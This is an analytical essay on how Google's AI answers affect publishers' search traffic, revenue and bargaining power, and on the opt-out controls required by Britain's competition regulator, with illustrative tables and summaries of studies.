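Many people who see a home page in ordinary results have typed the site's name and intend to visit it. AI answers rarely appear on such searches, so their links get few of these clicks. Comparing whole sites therefore makes links in AI answers look less attractive than they are. Comparing the same pages is fairer, although a page may still appear for different queries in AI answers than in ordinary results.

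The new data are also ambiguous for news sites. Wilson-Beales notes that an AI Overview can contain a Top Stories box, Google's usual row of news headlines, and that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the AI report counts clicks on it. If it does, some of the higher rates may come from headlines that people would have clicked anyway. Google also reports separately on AI features in Discover. On most of the publisher sites Wilson-Beales checked, these features made up a large part of the site's visibility in Discover but a much smaller part of its clicks there.

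### Why click-through rates cannot show lost visits

Even a complete and accurate click-through rate for AI answers would not show how many visits they displace. The table shows clicks to two gardening sites from 1,000 searches about weeds. An AI answer cites both sites each time, but one ranks first in the ordinary results and the other ranks fifteenth. The first site's clicks on its ordinary link, with and without an answer, match the rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, and the other numbers are invented.

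| | Site ranked first | Site ranked fifteenth |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks if there were no AI answer | 230 | 5 |
| Clicks on the ordinary link, with an AI answer | 120 | 2 |
| Clicks on the link in the AI answer | 30 | 30 |
| Click-through rate in the AI answer | 3% | 3% |
| Change in visits | −80 | +27 |

Search Console would show both owners 1,000 AI impressions, 30 clicks and a click-through rate of 3%, although one site lost 80 visits and the other gained 27. If each site averaged 2% across all its search results, both would belong to the half of sites that do better in AI features by Google's measure. A site that the answer didn't cite would have no entry in the AI report, even if its ordinary link lost half its clicks.

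To calculate its loss, a publisher needs to know how many clicks it would have received without an AI answer (the table's first row). Records of actual clicks don't include that number. Google's figure of "billions of clicks" a week has the same limitation, because some of the people who clicked would otherwise have clicked an ordinary link, perhaps to the same site.

Google could find the missing number by hiding AI answers from a random group of users, as Agarwal and Sen did, and telling each site how many clicks came from each group. For example, if Google hid them from 1% of users, a site might get 1,500 clicks from that group and 99,000 from everyone else. The other users would then have supplied 1,000 clicks per 1% of users, so AI answers would have reduced their visits to the site by a third. If people click independently, a count of 1,500 would vary by chance by around 39 clicks,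 or less than 3%. For a site with only 15 clicks from the group, the variation would be about a quarter, so Google would have to combine small sites or use a larger group. Keeping the same people in the group for a year would also let Google measure whether habits change over time, which a two-week experiment cannot do.

Google could also release data on clicks on ordinary links for the same query, with and without an AI answer on the page. This would be less reliable, because Google decides when to show an AI answer. For example, it might start answering a query after a news story has died down, when fewer people want to read about it anyway. But Agarwal and Sen's results suggest that this bias may be small, so matched data from the whole web could still give a useful estimate.

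Publishers can't obtain either kind of data on their own. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of Google's AI features as a test and estimated that they had supplied 21% of its clicks. But opting out removes only the site's link from an AI answer, and the answer can stay on the page.

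## What lost visits cost, and why a single publisher cannot set a price

A lost visit costs a publisher whatever that visitor would have brought in. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, each AI Overview displaced 0.23 organic clicks on average. If a visit earns 2 cents, a thousand AI answers cost publishers as a group

**1,000 × 0.23 × $0.02 = $4.60**

The 0.23 comes from an experiment, but the 2 cents is just a round number, and the loss is proportional to it.

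### The value of a visit

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate what a page view earns from display advertising. They start from an average of 5.22 ads on a news article and use prices of $3.28 to $9.37 per thousand ads. They assume that publishers fill 75% to 90% of the ad spaces and keep 70% of what advertisers pay. The result is $8.99 to $30.81 per thousand page views, or roughly 0.9 to 3.1 cents each. Google has put the value of a visit to a news site higher, at 6 to 8 cents.

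| Basis | Value of a visit | Loss per thousand AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Display advertising, low estimate | 0.9 cents | $2.07 |
| Round number | 2 cents | $4.60 |
| Display advertising, high estimate | 3.1 cents | $7.09 |
| Google's figures for news sites | 6–8 cents | $13.80–$18.40 |

Google published its figures to show how much news publishers gain from free traffic, so it had a reason to choose high ones. But if the traffic is worth as much as Google says, publishers also lose more when it disappears.

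Websites as a whole could lose less advertising than the table suggests, because many pages have no ads. Xu and colleagues found ads on about half of the pages that AI Overviews cited, ranging from 27% for travel to 63% for hobbies and leisure. If half of the lost clicks would have gone to pages with ads, a thousand answers cost publishers about $1.00 to $3.50 in display advertising. But a site can lose more than one page view with each lost click, because some visitors go on to read other pages. Internal links account for roughly 40% of Wikipedia's traffic, according to research that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite.

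Counting only ad revenue also leaves out subscriptions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one search visitor in 2,000 takes out a subscription worth $100. That adds 5 cents to the value of the average visit, so a newspaper that also earns 2 cents per visit from ads would lose $16.10 per thousand answers. Agarwal and Sen mention other benefits that are harder to price, including brand recognition and knowledge of what readers like. They warn that a fee for each citation could leave publishers uncompensated for a substantial part of their losses.

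Some sites report far heavier losses than these averages. Xu and colleagues mention Stereogum, a music site that blamed AI Overviews for a 70% loss in advertising revenue, and The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Neither case shows how much of the fall AI Overviews caused. But a much smaller fall can close a site, because most of an article's cost comes before anyone reads it. A site that spends $90 for every $100 it earns will lose money if its revenue drops by 17% and its costs stay the same.

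### What Google earns from the same page

Google earns money when people click ads on the results page. In Agarwal and Sen's control group, people clicked about 20 ads per thousand searches with an AI Overview. If advertisers paid $1 a click (an invented price), Google would earn about $20 from those searches, more than four times the $4.60 that publishers lose. But hiding the AI Overviews left clicks on ads unchanged, so Google would have earned about $20 without them too. Publishers would therefore be claiming much more money if they asked for a share of what Google earns from pages with AI answers than if they asked for the same share of what the answers add.

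Publishers' lost advertising revenue is also small next to the search advertising market. Over two weeks, participants who saw AI Overviews made 8.7 fewer organic clicks than those who did not. At 2 cents a click, that is about $4.50 per person per year, or $450 million for 100 million people with the same habits. Search advertising in the United States brought in $102.9 billion in 2024, according to industry figures cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan.

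Google can also sell ads inside AI Overviews, and by late 2025 it had extended these ads to more devices and countries. Xu and colleagues found none inside the 7,583 AI Overviews they collected in the spring of 2026, and only 2.2% of the results pages with those overviews had a Google ad anywhere. But ads are most common on searches by people who want to buy something, and few of the trending queries in the sample were such searches. An AI answer about weeds is a more natural place for an ad, since the reader may need weedkiller.

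Ads have taken a growing share of clicks on shopping searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *Data* (2026) reports Similarweb figures for four product categories in the United States, compiled by the search consultant Aleyda Solis. For headphones, the share of clicks going to organic results fell from 73% in January 2025 to 50% a year later, while the ad share rose from 16% to 36%. For jeans, the ad share rose from 18% to 34%. A share can rise just because other clicks disappear, but if ad clicks for headphones had not grown, organic clicks would have had to fall by about 70% to produce these numbers. Google has probably gained ad clicks on such searches. The figures don't show that AI answers are the reason, because Google may have changed the number or placement of ads during the year.

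AI answers also add to Google's costs. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) notes that generating a response takes substantial computing power, while ordinary search is comparatively cheap. If AI answers cost more and don't bring in more ad clicks, Google must have another reason to show them. Cohen and Davies (2026), in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, say Google introduced them to discourage people from using rival assistants such as ChatGPT. Google would then benefit from the searches it keeps, including the profitable ones about headphones. A two-week experiment on people who already use Google could not measure that benefit.

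### Why one publisher has little bargaining power

A supplier can normally refuse to sell at a price it dislikes. Singh and Scott Morton (2025), in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, argue that publishers cannot, because Google is a monopsonist, a buyer with market power. Google dominates search, so it is the dominant buyer of the content that search engines need. Until 2026, a publisher that withheld its pages from AI answers also lost search traffic. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, points out that publishers therefore could not credibly threaten to withhold them, and Google had no reason to pay. Google's opt-out has removed that penalty, but a publisher still has little bargaining power if another site can supply the same information.

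Suppose, for example, that ten gardening sites give the same advice about weeds, and that Google's answers on the subject are worth 100 to Google when it can use all ten. If one site leaves, the other nine still cover nearly everything, and the value falls to 99. If all ten leave, Google has only its model's training and a few weaker sources, and the value falls to 40. Suppose also that Google and whoever it bargains with split the gain from an agreement equally.

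| | Each site bargains alone | All ten bargain together |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Google with an agreement | 100 | 100 |
| Value to Google without one | 99 | 40 |
| Gain from the agreement | 1 | 60 |
| Payment | 0.5 to each site | 30 to the group |
| Total paid to the ten sites | 5 | 30 |

Together the sites add 60 to the value of the answers, but a site that bargains alone can withhold only the last 1. The example assumes that each site expects the other nine to reach a deal, that supplying content costs the sites nothing, that neither side benefits from the deal in any other way, and that bargaining is free. If each side had to spend 0.6 on lawyers, the deal would cost more than the 1 it is worth, and a site on its own would get nothing.

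Visits from citations weaken a single site's position further. Suppose links in the AI answers bring each site visits worth 2. An agreement with one site would then create a gain of 3, of which 1 goes to Google and 2 to the site. To split that gain equally, the site would have to pay Google 0.5. Google's comparison of itself to a newsstand rests on this logic, which holds for each site even if the answers reduce visits to all ten. As Liu explains, every publisher can gain from being cited while publishers as a group lose, because people click less once they have read an answer.

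Bargaining together is hard to sustain without a binding agreement. If the other nine sites hold out, the tenth might raise the value of Google's answers from 40 to 60 by returning alone. It would get half of that gain, or 10, compared with only 3 from the group's deal, so it has a strong reason to make its own deal. The German publishers who held out against Google News in 2014 gave up quickly, although they did so to recover traffic, not to win a better price. Competition law may also prevent rivals from setting prices together, which is one reason some publishers want laws that let them bargain collectively.

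A publisher with unique content does better. Suppose one of the ten sites is a large forum with thousands of first-hand reports that exist nowhere else, and losing it would cut the value of the answers from 100 to 80. It could get 10 by bargaining on its own, twice as much as ten interchangeable sites get in total. Reddit, which has a data-sharing agreement with Google, is in a similar position. So is a newspaper with a scoop, but only until other outlets report the same facts. Google can then base its answer on their reports, and the original's value to Google falls towards that of any other site.

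Unique content may be worth less than the example suggests if the buyer names a price instead of splitting the gain. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models an AI company that buys work from human creators. In the model, a company with enough market power offers too little to fund good work, and original creators face an "originality penalty" even though the company can't get their information elsewhere.

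### How lower revenue could reduce the supply of content

If publishers earn less and cannot charge for the use of their pages, they may produce less, leaving AI answers with less to draw on. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models this process. The search engine keeps a fraction *e* of each page's value and passes the rest to the publisher as visits. At *e* = 0 it is a classic search engine, and at *e* = 1 it answers everything itself and sends no visitors to publishers.

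A publisher can stay open to the search engine's crawler or block it and rely on subscriptions, licences and loyal readers. If its quality is *q*, on a scale from 0 to 1, it earns

**open: r × (1 − e) × q**

**closed: w × q − c**

where *r* is what quality earns from full search traffic, *w* is the smaller amount it earns from the alternatives, and *c* is the fixed cost of closing. The best publishers leave first, because they earn the most from the alternatives but pay no more to close. As they go, the average quality of the pages that search engines can still use declines.

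The amount of content depends on two rates. New pages appear at a rate *n*, which rises with the revenue of the publishers that remain open, and existing pages lose their value at a rate *d*. As *e* rises, *n* falls and *d* increases, because publishers switch from lasting guides to live updates and other material that an AI answer can't easily replace but that soon goes out of date. In the long run, the volume of useful content settles at

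**K × (1 − d ÷ n)**

where *K* is the most the web could sustain. If *d* is as large as *n*, nothing is left.

The next table applies these formulas to invented numbers. Quality is spread evenly among publishers, with r = 10, w = 5 and c = 1, so the best ones start to close once *e* passes 0.6.

| Fraction the search engine keeps (*e*) | New content (*n*) | Loss of value (*d*) | Long-run volume, as a share of *K* |
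|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 20% |

In Peyronnet's model, the web loses an eighth of its content as *e*, the share of a page's value that the search engine keeps, rises from 0 to 0.2. It loses well over half of what remains as *e* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. At about 0.61, just after the best publishers begin to leave, the volume of content eventually falls to zero. Peyronnet proves that such a threshold exists under the model's assumptions, but nobody has measured where it lies for the real web. Agarwal and Sen's data imply a 15% to 19% fall in clicks, but that figure doesn't measure *e* either, because *e* also includes the other ways a search engine keeps a page's value.

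In Peyronnet's model, a single search engine that plans for the long run stays below the threshold because it also needs publishers' pages. Competition weakens this incentive. A company that sends more visitors to publishers bears the whole cost, but its rivals can also use the content those visits help fund. Google would therefore have less reason to protect publishers as ChatGPT and other services answer a larger share of questions.

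Other models also find that AI answers can hurt the search engine that shows them. *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models creators who compete for visits and must spend effort to produce good work. In runs on real click data, AI Overviews reduced the search engine's long-run profit, and either citing or paying creators could raise it. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) adds that visits help reveal which sources are good, so when visits fall, ordinary search gets worse and people rely on AI answers even more.

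All of these models assume that creators respond to traffic or money. If most creators would write anyway, the loss of content would be much smaller. Peyronnet also mentions a contrasting model, in which AI takes over the easy work and the overall quality of people's contributions can rise.

### Evidence from Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

No study has yet measured how much AI answers in search have reduced the content that publishers produce. The closest evidence comes from volunteer sites after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

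*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites, where people were less likely to use ChatGPT instead. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to the other sites. Voting patterns were fairly stable, which suggests post quality did not change much.

The missing questions seem to have been mostly easier ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) covers 2020 to 2025 and finds that the decline was concentrated in easier subjects on which Stack Overflow already had plenty of material. Research summarised in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) likewise finds that newer users left in greater numbers and that the remaining questions are more complex. Losing another question on a well-covered topic, such as sorting a list, does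 little harm to what the site can teach people.

However, *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) finds that established answerers also wrote substantially fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, while people who had mainly asked questions wrote more. Among the answerers in the study, 4,506 stopped after the release, 2,802 continued and 611 started. Many of those who stopped might have done so anyway, but a site that loses its experts could eventually struggle with hard questions too.

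ChatGPT has affected editing on Wikipedia less than reading. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no change in the number of edits or editors that it could link to ChatGPT. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with articles that do not. The similar articles lost views and may also have received fewer edits, though the evidence on edits was inconclusive. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reports an immediate drop in activity when ChatGPT appeared. After accounting for changes in article editing, it found no lasting change in how much editors discuss articles and set policy. It can't show whether article editing declined, because it uses those edits as its baseline.

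These results carry over to search only in part. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow doesn't post a question, so the site loses content at once. Someone who reads an AI Overview about weeds was never going to write the gardening site's article, so that site loses revenue first and may cut back later. A study of the first year or two could therefore miss most of the effect. Wikipedia's editors are also unpaid, so their persistence is weak evidence of what a newspaper will do when it can't cover its wages. The editors' motives may still depend partly on readers, since Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research suggesting that volunteers have more incentive to contribute when their work reaches a larger audience.

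Some evidence comes from people who earn money from their work. Liu cites a study which found that photographers whose images had been put into an AI training dataset left their platform at a higher rate than others and uploaded less. They were reacting to training, though, not to lost visits. Cohen and Davies point to layoffs of journalists, including 600 jobs at risk at the publisher of the Mirror, a British newspaper. In the news report they cite, changing reading habits are given as a cause alongside AI, so we can't tell from it how many of those jobs depended on Google's AI answers.

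### What readers gain, and which content would survive

The loss to publishers could be smaller than the gain to readers. At $4.60 per thousand, each AI answer costs publishers less than half a cent. Someone who values an hour of free time at $20 would need to save about 0.8 seconds per answer to gain as much as publishers lose, and reading a short answer can easily save more than that. But Agarwal and Sen's participants didn't find information any easier to get with AI Overviews, and a wrong answer can waste far more time than it saves.

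Some of what publishers lose is not a loss to society, because a company that can't place an ad on a gardening site may spend the same money elsewhere. The more lasting harm would come if useful pages were never written. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan accept that fewer visits do not by themselves make people worse off, and say that the long-run result depends on how publishers respond.

Peyronnet's model includes users who always prefer a direct answer to a visit. Even with these users, the best combined outcome for users and the search engine requires the engine to keep less traffic than the level at which content dies out. If users get any value from visiting sites, the engine should usually keep less traffic than it would choose for itself. The model assumes that content depends on revenue from search, so it doesn't show how much content would survive without that revenue.

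Agarwal and Sen's experiment gave no sign that AI Overviews mainly remove visits worth little to publishers, such as those from people who want a single date and leave at once. Some of the lost visits were probably of this kind.

Much content would exist without search traffic, such as government tax rules, university course descriptions and posts that hobbyists write for pleasure. Many travel and health sites depend on subscriptions or direct sales, so they could still lose income when visits fall, even though under 30% of the travel and health pages in Xu and colleagues' data had ads. Sites about hobbies, sport and food rely more visibly on ads, which appeared on about 58% to 63% of the cited pages.

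The pages that survive may also differ from those that disappear. A company that makes weedkiller will keep publishing advice about weeds as long as the advice sells weedkiller, even if AI answers repeat it and few people visit the page. An independent site that tests ten products and finds that most lawns need none of them can't pay for its tests by selling weedkiller, so it needs another source of income.

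## Opting out of AI answers without leaving search

A publisher that loses more visits to AI answers than it gains from them may want to keep its pages out of those answers. Until June 2026, every way of doing so on Google also damaged the publisher's ordinary search listings. Google now offers a setting that doesn't affect those listings, and British rules have required Google to offer one since 3 December 2026. Many publishers still haven't used it, because AI answers continue to appear in search results even when a publisher's site is excluded from them.

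### The older controls

The oldest way to give Google instructions about a site is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may fetch. Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for both ordinary search and AI answers. If a site blocks Googlebot to keep its content out of AI answers, Google also can't read its pages to rank them. Site owners can instead add a noindex tag to a single page, but this removes the page from Search completely.

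A milder instruction called nosnippet stops Google from showing a snippet of the page's text. It also keeps the page out of AI Overviews, because Google bases its answers only on pages that may appear with a snippet. The page stays in the ordinary results, but only as a title and a link, which gives people less reason to click on it. Axel Springer's outlets lost 8% of their visits when Google shortened their snippets in 2014.

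Site owners can add a Google-Extended entry to robots.txt to control whether Google uses their pages for training and some grounding outside Search. The entry does not affect ordinary results, but it also does not keep pages out of AI Overviews or AI Mode.

| Control | Keeps pages out of AI answers in Search | Effect on ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | Yes | Google cannot read the pages, so they lose most of their visibility |
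| noindex | Yes | The pages disappear |
| nosnippet | Yes | The pages appear without an extract |
| Google-Extended | No | None |
| Search Console setting (from June 2026) | Yes | None, according to Google |

Before the new setting, a publisher had to supply content for AI answers or give up visibility in search. In the earlier example of two gardening sites, the top-ranked site would have lost its remaining 150 visits if it had left Search. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* notes that Google acknowledged the problem in January 2026, when it said it was exploring ways for sites to opt out of AI features alone.

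### The Search Console setting

Google began testing the new setting with some British website owners on 3 June 2026. It began applying their choices on 17 June, and some American accounts had the setting by July. The setting has been available to all websites worldwide since 31 August, according to a Google note quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

Every site is included in AI answers unless its owner opts out. The owner can exclude the whole site or one directory, such as the gardening site's folder of guides. A directory without its own setting inherits the setting of the nearest level above it that has one. Google says changes usually take effect within a few days.

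Exclusion covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. Google says it does not use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. It may still use excluded pages to run Search as a whole, for example to help its systems interpret the language of queries. It also warns site owners that AI features may show similar content from other sites.

Publishers still have to use Google-Extended to refuse training. That setting also stops the Gemini app from grounding its answers in their pages, so a publisher that wants visits from the app can't refuse training.

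### What the British rules require

In October 2025 Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), decided that Google had "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set binding rules for the company under a 2024 law. The CMA proposed a rule on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed the final version, the Publisher Conduct Requirement, on 3 June. It was the CMA's first such rule for Google.

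The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers effective controls over grounding and training, covering AI answers in Search and Google's other AI services, such as the Gemini app. For grounding in Search, publishers must be able to withhold individual directories now and individual pages from 3 March 2027. Google may not get around a publisher's choice by acquiring the same content from another source.

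Google also must not penalise publishers for opting out, for example by ranking their pages lower in ordinary results. The other obligations protect publishers based in any country, but apply only to AI answers that people in the UK see. The ban on penalties applies worldwide because, as the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains, publishers might otherwise fear that Google would lower their rankings abroad.

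The CMA expects Google to report impressions, clicks and click-through rates for AI features separately from the rest of Search, and to label the visits that come from those features. A newspaper could then use its own records to check whether those visitors read on, subscribe or leave at once. Google objected that publishers already had the tools to judge the quality of their visits. The CMA disagreed, and said publishers would trust their own measurements more than Google's. Publishers could also use the labels to test, by their own definition of a good click, Google's claim that AI answers bring better ones.

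Finally, Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and must give people a clear way to reach them. Many respondents to the consultation wanted a stricter standard, such as a duty to make the links prominent. Google objected to a draft that referred to sources making a "significant contribution" to an answer, saying that such sources were hard to identify and that it might have to list dozens of irrelevant ones. The CMA accepted that the phrase was ambiguous and dropped it. The final wording lets Google weigh attribution against user experience and "design aesthetics", so a link that phone users see only after expanding the answer might still be acceptable.

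### Disputes over the controls

Google opposed controls for single pages, saying it would have to crawl pages repeatedly, at a cost to itself and to publishers, and that people would get inconsistent results. The CMA had seen no evidence that more crawling would be necessary, and pointed out that Google already follows comparable instructions for single pages. A newspaper could use the control to withhold an exclusive investigation but not the short news items in the same directory. The CMA did give Google nine months for this control instead of six.

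Several respondents wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. They argued that a publisher might need to appear in AI Overviews because of their prominence, and with a single control would then have to supply its content to AI Mode too. Google replied that the two increasingly work as one product, because people move between them during a search. The CMA thought separate controls could work but would complicate the choice, and it had seen no evidence that publishers needed them.

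The publishers' worry seems reasonable, since AI Mode probably sends fewer visits per search. But publishers can't easily prove this, because the CMA also declined to require separate click figures for each feature. Google had argued that such figures would be too volatile to be useful.

Outside Search, Google objected to separate controls for training and grounding. It said they would allow "free-riding", because publishers could accept grounding, which brings them visits, and refuse the training that makes the product possible. The CMA did not require separate controls. Google is right that the product can't exist unless someone supplies training data, but a publisher can reply that it has no reason to accept the same terms for both uses, because only grounding can send it visitors.

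The CMA sided with publishers on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Publishers feared that Google could fine-tune its models on pages it could no longer use for grounding. Google said that the models used for AI answers also help to rank ordinary results, so leaving pages out of fine-tuning could make it worse at judging their relevance. It later told the CMA that it could exclude withheld pages when fine-tuning models that only write AI answers, which removes much of the conflict. Google doesn't have to remove content already in a model, so a publisher that opts out late gets less protection.

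#### Consent and copyright

Some publishers argued that Google should need their explicit consent before using their pages in AI answers. They said they had let Google crawl their sites only so that it could list and link to them. Under an opt-in rule, Google would have had to leave every site whose owner never opens Search Console out of AI answers. The CMA kept the opt-out without deciding whether AI answers need a copyright owner's permission. It said that the British government was working on copyright separately, and that the opt-out rule dealt only with problems arising from Google's position in search.

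Google complained that the rule could put it under heavier restrictions than its closest AI rivals. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, also warned of two tiers of obligations, in which Google would need effective consent for grounding while other AI developers would only have to obey copyright law. Some difference in treatment is reasonable because a publisher could already block OpenAI's crawlers without losing its place in Google's results, but could not keep its pages out of Google's AI answers without losing that place.

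The CMA accepted part of Google's argument about rivals. It dropped a plan to make Google publish accuracy figures for its AI answers, because readers would have had no figures from other companies to compare them with. Google must still explain how it checks accuracy.

#### Open datasets

The ban on getting withheld content from other sources exempts open-source datasets, which anyone may download. Many respondents said Google could use these datasets to ignore their choice to withhold content, and that some of them may not be legal. The CMA answered that its rule covers pages Google collects by crawling, and that open datasets are available to everyone. The exemption probably matters most for training, because a two-year-old copy of a newspaper can help train a model but is little use for answering questions about today's news.

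### A separate crawler for AI

Many publishers wanted Google to use one crawler for ordinary search and another for AI. They could then block the AI crawler in robots.txt, as they already do with OpenAI's, and see in their own server records what Google was fetching and for which purpose. Respondents also said separate crawlers would work better with outside tools and content marketplaces. Cloudflare, which sells tools for managing crawlers, supported the proposal.

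Google called the idea of a second crawler an extreme remedy that would bring high costs and disrupt Search. Microsoft, which runs a rival search engine, also thought it disproportionate. Some publishers doubted Google's cost estimates, since Google already runs several crawlers. The Guardian's owner and DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, said a second crawler would add little to the load on their servers.

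The CMA concluded that better controls would be about as effective as separate crawlers and would cost much less. The small extra load that separate crawlers would put on each site would add up across the billions of sites in Google's index. Google already runs crawlers besides Googlebot, but they do far less crawling, so they give little indication of what it would cost to copy the whole web twice. According to figures the CMA cites, Googlebot accounted for about 50% of web crawling in May 2025, compared with 3.3% for Google's image crawler and 4.3% for its other crawlers.

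Even with separate crawlers, publishers would still have had to trust Google, because it could pass a page from the search crawler to its AI systems without this showing in the publisher's server records. The CMA would have to inspect Google's systems under either arrangement. It is relying on its investigative powers and on reports from Google, which are due every six months in the first year. Several respondents had asked for an independent audit at the start, but the CMA did not think it necessary.

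### Payment terms

Some respondents told the CMA that publishers would not feel able to opt out while AI Overviews were so prominent, and would therefore still struggle to get a fair price. They asked it to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA said that the new controls would help correct the imbalance in bargaining power. It promised to monitor whether publishers could secure fair payment, and to bring forward further measures "if needed". It will look for signs such as new deals between Google and publishers.

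The number of deals may be a poor measure of success. Google could pay a few publishers that have unique material, while the rest still have little bargaining power because other sites can supply the same information.

### Why a site might stay in AI answers

The table uses the two gardening sites to show how opting out can reduce a site's visits from 1,000 searches about weeds. It assumes that when a site opts out, nobody who would have clicked its link in the AI answer clicks its ordinary link instead.

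| | Site ranked first | Site ranked fifteenth |
|---|---|---|
| The AI answer cites the site | 150 | 32 |
| The site opts out, but the answer remains | 120 | 2 |
| There is no AI answer | 230 | 5 |

The site ranked first would be better off if there were no AI answers, but opting out cuts its visits from 150 to 120, because the answer still appears and links to other sites replace its own. If the site ranked fifteenth opted out, it would lose nearly all its visits, so it has no reason to, even if it dislikes how Google uses its work.

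Opting out could pay off if Google stopped answering some of the searches. Google says it shows an AI Overview only when it has high confidence in the answer's quality, so the loss of an important source might make it show fewer. The site ranked first would break even if the answer disappeared from about 27% of the searches:

**(0.27 × 230) + (0.73 × 120) = 150**

This is very unlikely for common advice on weeds, which many other sites can supply, but more plausible for the results of a test that only one site has run. From March 2027, that site will be able to withhold only the test results from AI answers and let its more ordinary pages still appear in them.

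News sites may have more to lose from opting out, because Google sometimes puts its Top Stories box inside an AI Overview. NewzDash, which sells tracking of news visibility, found this in 15.5% of the American results with Top Stories that it tracked and 17.46% of the British ones. It did not publish its sample sizes. In those results, the usual separate box was missing, so a publisher could not count on appearing there instead.

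NewzDash's founder, John Shehata, thinks a publisher that opts out will probably lose its place in the Top Stories boxes inside AI Overviews. Google had not confirmed this when Wilson-Beales wrote about the setting on 1 December. The British ban on penalties may not prevent this, because it covers only results outside AI features. If Google treats these boxes as part of the AI feature, it could leave the publisher out without breaking that part of the rule.

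### Early use of the setting

There seems to be no public figure for how many sites have opted out. The CMA requires Google's compliance reports to include data on publishers' use of the controls, and expects Google to publish at least a summary.

Southern (2026) pointed out in June, in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data*, that the opt-out setting arrived before the data publishers needed to judge it. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, head of Candr Media, which owns the review site Trusted Reviews. According to Abu-Fadel, Dicker said publishers did not want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brought. The Economist Group had not tested the setting either. An executive at the Daily Mail said it still mattered to be where users are.

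Not all publishers favoured waiting. In *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, Tobitt (2026) reported a call in July for publishers to use the setting. But some can't, because their new deals with Google prevent it.

David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards, told Digiday that Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they choose to stay in its AI answers, so it doesn't have to offer them anything else. Google has made links in its AI features more prominent and added carousels of timely articles. These changes are consistent with that strategy, but Google could also have made them simply to make its answers more useful.

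Schwartz reported the release of click data on 1 December, so publishers can now use it to decide whether to opt out. Wilson-Beales advises them to add up their clicks from AI features and treat the total as the traffic they would risk by opting out. The actual loss could be smaller, because some of those readers would arrive through ordinary links instead. The total also leaves out any readers a site might win back by opting out.

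The only measured result so far comes from one site, which Southern described in November. Its opt-out test suggested that about 21% of its clicks had come from AI features, and also showed a possible rise in clicks on its ordinary listings. A site that loses 210 of its 1,000 Google clicks by opting out needs just over a quarter more clicks on its ordinary links to make up for the loss. That seems a lot to expect when the AI answer still appears above them, though this site's experience may not be typical.

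Page-level controls will make better tests possible. A publisher with several thousand guides could withhold a random half of them from AI answers and compare each half's total search clicks before and after. Seasonal changes and changes in Google's ranking would affect both halves alike. If the publisher kept guides on the same subject in the same half, so that they did not replace each other in AI answers, the difference between the two halves' changes in clicks would be a good estimate of how many clicks it loses by opting out.

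### News publishers that blocked AI crawlers

The earlier figure of a loss of about 7% of weekly traffic at publishers that blocked AI crawlers comes from a study by Zhao and Berman. From mid-2023, many news publishers used robots.txt to block the crawlers of AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The study's main sample is 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which eventually blocked at least one AI crawler. Zhao and Berman used archived copies of the sites' robots.txt files to determine roughly when each of the 24 did so.

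Because the sites began blocking at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare each one with sites that had not yet blocked any AI crawler or never did. They looked at the 12 weeks before each block and the six weeks after. They used only data from before May 2024 so that the launch of AI Overviews would not affect the result. They repeated the comparison with traffic estimates from Similarweb and Semrush, and with browsing records from Comscore's panel of American households. Some of these comparisons included more news sites.

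| Traffic data | Estimated change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The three estimates are similar, but only Similarweb's rules out zero loss. The Comscore result is the most important, because it comes from people's browsing and can't be due to bots that stopped visiting. But it is also the least certain, and with another statistical method the estimated loss was only 1.8%.

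Several checks support the conclusion that blocking caused the loss. Before the blocking, traffic at these sites had followed the same trend as at the others, and a recent fall in visits did not make a site more likely to block. Of the 24 sites, 19 changed nothing else in their robots.txt files around the same time. When Zhao and Berman assigned random blocking dates to the sites that did block, none of their 50 trials produced a loss as large as the real one.

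The explanation is less convincing. AI services sent news sites very few visitors at the time, so lost referrals can't account for a fall of 7%. Zhao and Berman mainly blame fewer mentions in AI answers, but a block does not remove articles from a model already trained on them, so it is hard to see how mentions could have dropped enough within six weeks. A lasting loss of familiarity with a newspaper's name should also, if anything, grow over time, but the estimates, though still negative, stopped being statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

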